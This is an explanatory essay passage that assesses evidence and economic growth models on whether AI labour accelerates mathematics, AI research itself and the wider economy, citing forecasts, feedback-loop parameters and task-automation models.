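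Some delays have nothing to do with research. Chan and colleagues list supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation among reasons even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Governments could choose to shorten some of these delays.

### More papers or more discoveries?

Counts of papers are a poor measure of whether AI has sped up science, because AI makes papers easier to write. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has already produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution by late November. That shows how many mathematicians use AI, but not how much more they discover. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie notes that AI is associated with larger research teams overall,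 although individual mathematicians working with it now produce research-grade results.

The best evidence of new discoveries by AI comes from mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory and computers can often check it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

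These results show that AI labour can produce important discoveries as well as more papers, but not how much faster mathematics is advancing. Mathematicians may not have worked on a problem for all of the 80 years it stayed open, and AI companies choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce. Some of the progress also comes from applying known methods on a larger scale. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and mathematicians still do not know whether ranks have an upper limit.

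Even in mathematics, people do part of the work. In November, three computer scientists published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking that it is correct. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. If they are right, the number of solved problems could rise much faster than the mathematical knowledge people can use.

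Evidence from experimental fields will take longer to arrive. If AI makes drug discovery much more productive in 2026, the number of approved drugs may not rise as a result until well into the 2030s.

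## Does AI labour speed up AI research itself?

AI research can enlarge its own workforce because a better AI model can itself do research, whereas a better cancer drug does not add cancer researchers. Anthropic reports that AI systems already do a growing share of its development work, although none can yet design and build a successor without people.

Forecasters call this process the software feedback loop when it runs on a fixed stock of chips:

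1. AI systems do research on AI software, which includes model designs, training methods, training data and the tools around a model.
2. Some of this research succeeds, so the same chips can run more copies of a model or train a better one.
3. The larger or more capable AI workforce does more research than before.
4. The easiest improvements are gone, so the next one takes more work.

The outcome depends on a parameter usually written r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years of work. If efficiency doubles by the time the total reaches 2,000, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. In the ideas production function, r equals λ/β. With no penalty for duplicated work, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.3 for the whole economy and 5 for chip density.

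Once AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers supply it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. If the first takes two months, the rest go as follows:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29 months | 9 years |
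| 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 17 days | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 days | 7 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one. Even if r is high, the acceleration would end as software approached the limits of what the chips could do, and nobody knows where those limits are.

### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If software efficiency doubles twice in the time research effort doubles once, r is about 2.

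For software, Eth and Davidson collected studies of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Efficiency doubled every 9 to 16 months in image recognition and every 4 to 6 months in translation. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That probably understates progress, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, but falling prices probably overstate software progress. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months.

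They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster, which puts r above one. The result is sensitive to both rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Using those rates for research effort gives:

| Doubling time of software efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
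|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Even these figures may be too high, because computing power for experiments grew along with staff and accounted for some of the progress. When Cunningham and colleagues count both inputs, effort roughly triples each year. They assume that efficiency also tripled each year, which gives an r of exactly one. A newer estimate they list, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training, would give an r of 2.1. The historical data are therefore compatible with either outcome, though most of these combinations put r above one.

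Eth and Davidson also expect a jump in speed when automation is complete, because the chips that trained the model could run millions of copies of it. They roughly estimate that the doubling time would fall from six months to one or two. The first automated researchers might be far less productive. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. At the present rate of efficiency gains, this gap would shrink about fourfold a year.

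### When AI does only part of the research

An r above one is enough for acceleration only when AI systems do all the research. While people still do much of it, better software raises research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case:

r × (% gain in research effort from 1% better models) × (% gain in models from 1% better software) > 1.

They measure how good models are with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the computing power used in training has historically added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If r equals one, progress then sustains its own acceleration when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

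Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for experienced programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Staff probably overestimated their gains, and Kwa's more careful estimate of 2.5 times gives only 6% per point.

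This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but weaker evidence that it was not self-sustaining at the end. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it was 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold would fall to about 7% if software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. But making researchers four times as productive increases research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power.

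### Will automated researchers run out of experiments?

A company with a million automated AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would have very little computing power for each researcher's experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the effect of this shortage depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If σ is above one, more research labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the outcome depends on r, as before. If σ is exactly one, r has to be higher. For example, if computing accounts for 60% of research spending, r must exceed 2.5. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers join, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

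They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the companies' response should show how easily they could swap one for the other. In the first version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes. The second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing power, and σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

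An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a company then gives each researcher 100 times as much computing power. Its spending has shifted towards computing, which became cheaper, and σ is 2. But suppose its largest models now take 1,000 times as much computing to train. A full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. If the input is full-size experiments, spending has shifted towards an input that became more expensive, and σ is 0.5.

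Whitfill and Wu's first version has better data, but it is incomplete. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis would not change the result, but doing so reverses the result. The second version has a more basic problem. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, although the second version is supposed to track changes in that number. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing as its final training runs, a ratio 27 times higher than the one assumed. The error would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but it could badly distort the result if the ratio changed over the decade.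 Both estimates also rest on only 27 observations, so neither deserves much confidence.

The underlying disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. This works if they keep testing models of the same ability. If the company uses the gain to train a better model instead, an experiment at the new model's scale takes as many chips as before. Small experiments would avoid this problem if their results carried over to large models, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they often don't. Software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Perhaps researchers found improvements that suit large models because companies were building them. In that case, researchers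 could look for other kinds of improvement if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Training also takes time. A twofold efficiency gain could cut a four-month training run to two months, but the company could not also use that gain to make the model better.

AI companies could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to distinguish between plausible values of σ. If the two inputs have equal weight in the CES formula, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply effort by 1.8 when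 σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 when it is 2.

### Picking the easy improvements

AI agents might also do useful research without any help and still not set off an intelligence explosion. In *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty explain how this could happen by comparing improvements to apples at different heights. Agents pick the low ones faster and more cheaply than people do, but cannot reach the high ones, however many agents a company runs. People are slower but can reach higher. The company should therefore start with agents and switch to people once people are cheaper.

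Suppose people can speed up a training program by one percentage point for every $2,500, which is METR's estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent's first point costs $500, and each further point costs twice as much as the one before. A company should then buy three points from agents, for $3,500 in total, and the rest from people, because a fourth point from agents would cost $4,000. On a budget of $5,000, it gets 3.6 points instead of 2 from people alone. On a budget of $100,000, it gets 41.6 instead of 40, and a new model that makes every agent improvement ten times cheaper raises this only to 44.7. People still produce most of the speedup on the large budget, even though the agents in this example need no supervision.

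Results from early 2026 fit a pattern in which AI systems find small improvements more easily than large ones. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a combined gain of roughly 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon, a training method invented by people, cut the training time by 21%, while two improvements credited to AI systems cut it by about 1% each. Large improvements are hard to find partly because most attempts fail. The Decoder reports that the speedrun's leading contributors spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

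The model predicts a burst of progress with each new generation of agents, followed by a stall. It does not rule out an explosion, because the easy improvements may help a company build the next generation sooner. If each generation can make improvements hard enough to make the next one much better, the stalls get shorter and the feedback loop drives progress. People's discoveries can also create new easy improvements for agents to find. If agents can eventually make every improvement people can, there is no reason to switch back to people. Agents have already become able to solve much harder problems in mathematics since March, as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows, but mathematicians, unlike AI researchers, do not have to wait for a training run to find out whether an idea works.

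Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writing for METR (2026), list several reasons an acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Has AI progress sped up?

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives each model's loss on the company's own code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 (40%), and that of the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics was about 0.76 (47%).

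METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown, because each doubling of computing power lowers loss by less than the one before.

This is strong evidence that pretraining has sped up, but the figure of seven partly reflects a slow starting period. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer, neither of which the measure captures. Some of the change in 2026 may reflect pretraining improving again after a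 long pause.

The measure has other weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. If the same text takes 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model predicts the text equally well. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it has little test data.

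Loss also does not translate simply into ability. Some of the text is impossible to predict, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows the minimum. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a third of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.5, but two thirds if it is 0.65.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The timing supports this, because OpenAI's researchers made little use of agents until the spring, and design work on any model that finished pretraining early in the year must have begun before then. Automation could explain more of the later gains. Better training data may also have helped, especially if it included more code similar to OpenAI's own.

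OpenAI could separate these causes with data it probably has:

| Possible cause | What would test it |
|---|---|
| More computing power | Train a model with the 2025 methods and data, but 2026 amounts of computing |
| Better data | Train with the 2025 methods on the 2026 data, and measure loss on other kinds of text |
| Research by people | List the main improvements, what each contributed, and when someone first proposed it |
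| Research by AI | Count the improvements that AI systems proposed, and have randomly chosen teams work with older models |
| Measurement | Report loss per byte of text instead of per token, on a larger test set |

Comparisons between companies would help too. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies that make little use of agents improve just as fast, automation is probably not the main cause.

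METR's investigation of Anthropic gives more direct evidence that AI labour speeds up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 60% of a doubling in speed, for example, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

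thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling of speed cannot support that forecast. If agents make researchers twice as productive once and then stop improving, progress is faster but does not keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Above one, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and below one its effects die out. Progress can be rapid when the number is below one, and the number can pass one before any acceleration is visible.

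Changes other than AI labour have sped up AI progress before. When developers introduced reasoning models, they also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, and capabilities accelerated on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the jump in capabilities with Anthropic's Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR's judgement about Anthropic is more credible than a guess from public scores because METR has access to internal data. However, a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without further growth in staff or chips, and no company has tested whether it would.

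### Why experts expect different outcomes

Better data may not bring experts into agreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks.

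The report describes four ways automation could develop:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and people eventually have almost no part in it.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to keep progress accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, but progress has to wait for the tasks it cannot do.
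- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues found that each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. A model's struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard could be read as a lack of general intelligence or as a result of poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, some people expect the rest to follow, while others think these were the easiest tasks to describe and check. People could dispute the fall in OpenAI's loss in the same way, since loss is very easy to measure and AI systems are good at improving things that are.

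Still, there was broad agreement that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for now. Forecasts from around that time were cautious. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave an 8% chance that growth in effective computing power (hardware and software combined) would triple by 2029. Experts gave 20%. METR's finding at Anthropic uses a different measure, but it suggests that these probabilities were too low. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

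The workshop's participants also disagreed about how much automated AI research would change the rest of the world. Some thought that any AI system able to do AI research could also do most other things. Others thought that it would need a lot of new data for each field, or would have to learn by trial and error at the speed of real experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with fast progress in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. An AI company could then automate nearly all of its own research well before its models were much more useful to a hospital or a construction firm.

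## What do growth models say AI labour would do to the economy?

Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth range from an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth so fast that income becomes infinite before 2060. The models behind them differ most in how they treat work that AI cannot yet do.

### When the change is small

For small changes, economists use a shortcut called Hulten's theorem. When one activity in a competitive economy becomes slightly cheaper,

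% gain in total productivity = the activity's share of the economy × % cost saving.

If accounting makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.1%. Nobody has to work out how accounting contributes to the rest of the economy, because its price already reflects what a little more of it is worth to buyers.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the next ten years of AI. The calculation dates from 2024, when the first version came out. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and firms could profitably hand over about 23% of those within a decade. Experiments with early chatbots suggested a saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour was a little over half of total costs:

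20% × 23% ≈ 4.6% of tasks

27% × 0.535 ≈ 14.4% saved on each

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years.

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Of the inputs, the share of tasks has probably changed most since then. The 23% came from a study of what it cost to automate visual tasks, and the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. The saving on each task may have changed less, even in programming, where two estimates imply savings close to Acemoglu's 27%. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied developers' pull requests by 1.46, which amounts to 32% less labour on each one. Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise in software releases, which amounts to 23% less labour per release.

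More generous inputs give a larger but still modest gain. If firms could hand over 80% of the exposed tasks and save 54% of the labour cost, the gain would be 4.6% over the decade. If 30% of tasks were exposed instead of 20%, the gain would be about 7%. That matches the 0.7 points a year that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated in a reply to Acemoglu, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). The theorem can't produce explosive growth with any inputs, because it multiplies a share by a saving, and the result can't be larger than the share.

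### Ten times the labour in a fifth of the economy

The theorem becomes unreliable when a change is large enough to alter the shares themselves. Suppose the tasks AI can do account for 20% of output, and they get ten times as much labour while nothing else changes. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the rest. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, as before, output becomes

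[0.8 + 0.2 × 10^ρ]^(1/ρ)

times its original level.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from 10 times the labour | Gain from 100 times | Gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 58% | 151% | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 180% | 1,980% | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/10), which is Amdahl's law. The abundant tasks become so cheap that their share of total spending falls from 20% to 2.4%, and increasing their supply further adds almost no value. At σ = 1 their share stays at 20% however plentiful they become. Applying Hulten's theorem repeatedly to a large change without updating the share therefore assumes an elasticity of one.

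If σ is around 0.5, the size of the AI workforce matters much less than the range of tasks it can do. A tenfold error in the number of AI workers changes the result by about three percentage points. But if AI could do tasks worth 40% of output instead of 20%, the most it could add to output would rise from 25% to 67%.

The example leaves out what happens to the people who used to do these tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, unlimited AI labour would add 56% instead of 25%, because those tasks would get 25% more workers.

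### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled a whole economy this way. Production takes many tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and machines take over more of them every year. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP while slower ones expand. The same happens to automated tasks in the model. Machines do them so cheaply that people spend little on them, and a large part of income goes to whoever does the remaining tasks.

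This economy can grow steadily for a very long time. If firms automate the same fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, and automation is the only source of progress, income per person eventually grows at about

x ÷ (1 − σ).

At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% annual growth, roughly the American average since 1880. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines' share of income settles at about a third, even though the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

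Charles Jones, one of the three economists, has since tried to measure these quantities with Christopher Tonetti. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. They call this measurement "heroic". By their estimate, firms had automated 33% of private-sector tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023, or about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

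In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Machines' productivity at the tasks they do grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. This estimate depends heavily on the pace of automation derived from ChatGPT's responses. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

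Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which leads to small gains even from extreme automation. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so doing all of its tasks with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than 1% (2% if σ were 0.5). Infinite productivity in half of all human work, worth a third of GDP, would add about 19%. These figures assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If everyone who did the automated half moved to the other half and was just as good at it, the gain would be 48% instead of 19%.

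The large gains come at the end, as the last tasks disappear:

| Share of the economy with unlimited productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may stay with people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

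The full simulation lets automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In the first version, AI continues the past pattern of the private sector. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

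Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number Φ, which works much like the r of the software feedback loop. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and settles at Φn/(1 − Φ) if it is below one, where n is population growth. In the computer version, Φ is about 2.06. Starting from growth of 4.2%, a simple equation with this Φ reaches infinity in about 22 years, while the simulation takes about 40 because of the weak links. In the private-sector version, Φ is 0.95 and growth approaches 19% a year over several centuries. If Φ were 0.90, growth would approach 9% instead. The long-run forecasts therefore deserve much less confidence than the claim that acceleration would start slowly.

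The computer version begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its projections for the first years were wrong. This error does not rule out a later acceleration, because AI systems in 2020 could do very little office work.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simple example of a weak link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. In a talk with the same title as his paper, Jones predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

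Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. But many critics could accept weak links and still expect fast growth, because they expect automation to come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects earlier automation. If automation is the only source of growth, reaching 30% would require firms to automate 21% of the remaining tasks every year at σ = 0.3, compared with 1.7% in the past.

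Some evidence from AI research points to a pace well above 21%. If time horizons double every 131 days, Tadepalli's estimate of how much work each doubling automates implies that AI would automate 92% of the remaining research tasks in a year, though the estimate doesn't cover physical work such as rewiring buildings. The rate at which AI takes over remaining tasks across the whole economy would probably show which forecast is closer, but there is no good measurement of it yet.

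### The case for explosive growth

In an ordinary economy, investment alone cannot raise growth forever. A firm can buy more machines, but with the same number of workers, each extra machine adds less. If AI systems and robots could do everything people do, a firm could buy workers too. Output would then grow in proportion to capital:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

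Growth doesn't have to be explosive even if machines do all the work. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of that capital wears out each year. Each dollar of capital therefore produces $0.40 of output a year. If machines did all the work at that ratio, the economy would grow by 20% × 0.4 − 5% = 3% a year.

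But suppose hardware that costs $25,000 does $100,000 of work a year and loses a quarter of its value annually. Growth would be 20% × 4 − 25% = 55% a year. The argument therefore depends heavily on the cost of the hardware behind one human-equivalent worker. A worker who also needs a robot body, a power station and a supply of raw materials costs more than the chips alone.

Growth accelerates if technology also improves, because each dollar of capital then produces more every year. Aghion and colleagues describe four routes to an explosion:

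1. Machines do every task in producing goods, while technology keeps improving. Growth rises without limit but is finite at any given date.
2. Machines do every task in research. Better technology produces more capital, which produces better technology, and income becomes infinite at a definite date.
3. Machines do only some tasks in production and research, but the elasticity between tasks is one. If they do half of each, and new ideas build to a moderate extent on old ones, growth explodes when 1% better technology raises output by more than half a percent.
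4. AI first improves its own intelligence without limit, and then finds ways to make physical work more productive.

If the elasticity is below one, the third route is impossible, and the first two work only if AI takes over every essential task. The fourth still requires AI to speed up innovation in physical work, where the need for experiments and materials can slow it.

Epoch AI has identified another source of increasing returns, which comes from the fact that a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. It can also use twice as much computing to train the model, so that each copy does more work with the same hardware. If T is the computing used for training and I the computing used for inference, output is proportional to

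I × T^c.

The exponent c comes from techniques that trade training computing for inference computing. For example, a developer can train a smaller model for longer, so that it needs less computing to run. If ten times the training computing allows a tenfold cut in inference computing with the same results, c is 1. Earlier work by Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of computing raises output fourfold if c is 1 and 2.8-fold if c is 0.5.

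People do not offer this advantage. A university cannot copy a brilliant engineer, so it has to pay to educate each new one.

In Epoch AI's simplest illustration, AI systems make the chips they run on, half of all chips go to training, and c is 1. If the first doubling of the chip stock takes a year, the second takes about seven months, the third five months, and the fourth just over three months. The stock becomes infinite after three years. The illustration assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy reinvests all its output. Epoch AI expects the trade-off between training and inference to break down eventually, because producing any good takes some minimum amount of computation. The increasing returns would then last for a limited number of doublings.

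The argument also depends on twice as many copies doing twice as much useful work. This rules out weak links, so the argument is stronger for an economy in which AI already does everything than for the years before that. Falling prices cause a similar problem in those years. If AI produces four times as much software and customers value the extra software less, the value of output rises less than fourfold.

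Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that researchers at Epoch AI considered growth of 30% a year about as likely as not once AI can do all tasks. The article's own model is based on how many tasks AI will take over and how well those tasks can replace others. In that model, AI adds 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

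Past technologies spread far more slowly than any of these models would imply. According to Inference Magazine, the steam engine added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years and 0.38% for the next 20. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in the US economy until 1920. Factories had to rebuild around electric motors. An office can start using a new AI model the day it comes out, but it may also need years to reorganise its work before it benefits much.

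### From chips to digital workers

Few of these models say where AI labour comes from. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, starts with the money people invest in AI and follows it through three modules:

1. **AI development.** Investment pays for chips, data centres and research on better hardware and software. The result is a stock of effective compute, which counts both the number of operations and how efficiently software uses them.
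2. **Automation.** More effective compute for training widens the range of tasks AI can do. More for inference raises the number of digital workers on each of those tasks.
3. **The wider economy.** Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output. Households consume some of it, and the rest pays for more capital and more AI, which returns to the first module.

The second module works much like the earlier headcounts of AI workers, except that GATE must specify what every task requires. Digital workers can do a task only if the developer has trained a good enough model for it, so the owner of the chips has to choose between running more workers and training models that can do a wider range of tasks.

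GATE calculates the investment path that maximises total discounted consumption over time. Real investors may spend less. One optional setting lowers investment to reflect that companies do not capture all the benefits of their research. Another makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which would probably slow both investment and automation.

Under many settings, the loop from output back to AI investment can make growth accelerate. How much it accelerates depends on the user's inputs, so GATE is better for comparing assumptions than for producing a single forecast. These are probably the most important:

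- **Compute needed for full automation.** If it is a thousand times higher than expected, full automation comes about 2.7 years later when effective compute grows 13-fold a year, but 6.3 years later when it grows threefold.
- **Substitution between tasks.** In the example with 20% of output, tenfold AI labour adds 22% or 180% depending on this alone.
- **Displaced workers.** GATE allows two extremes. Either they all move smoothly to other tasks, or they leave the labour force for good. At σ = 0.5, this is the difference between 56% and 25% in the same example.
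- **Frictions and scarce inputs.** Building data centres and factories quickly costs more than building them slowly, and users can add a resource such as land that nobody can produce more of.

GATE also simplifies in ways that could make its results too high or too low. It assumes that compute determines which tasks AI can do, and leaves out the supply and quality of data. It treats physical tasks like cognitive ones and assumes that no new tasks appear. But it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, so it misses what AI scientists might contribute to medicine or materials.

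### Can wages rise while labour's share falls?

According to Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Capital accumulation makes the output of machines more plentiful, which raises the value of the human work that goes with it.

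Both effects appear in an invented economy with one unit of human labour, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between equally important tasks, and machines that match people at any task the machines can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 50% |
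| 100% | 16 | 17 | 1 | 6% |

When machines suddenly become able to do 80% of tasks instead of 50%, output rises by more than half and the wage falls by 61%. If the economy then builds four times as many machines, the wage rises to over six times its original level. Full automation brings it back down to 1, because an employer can then replace any worker with one machine.

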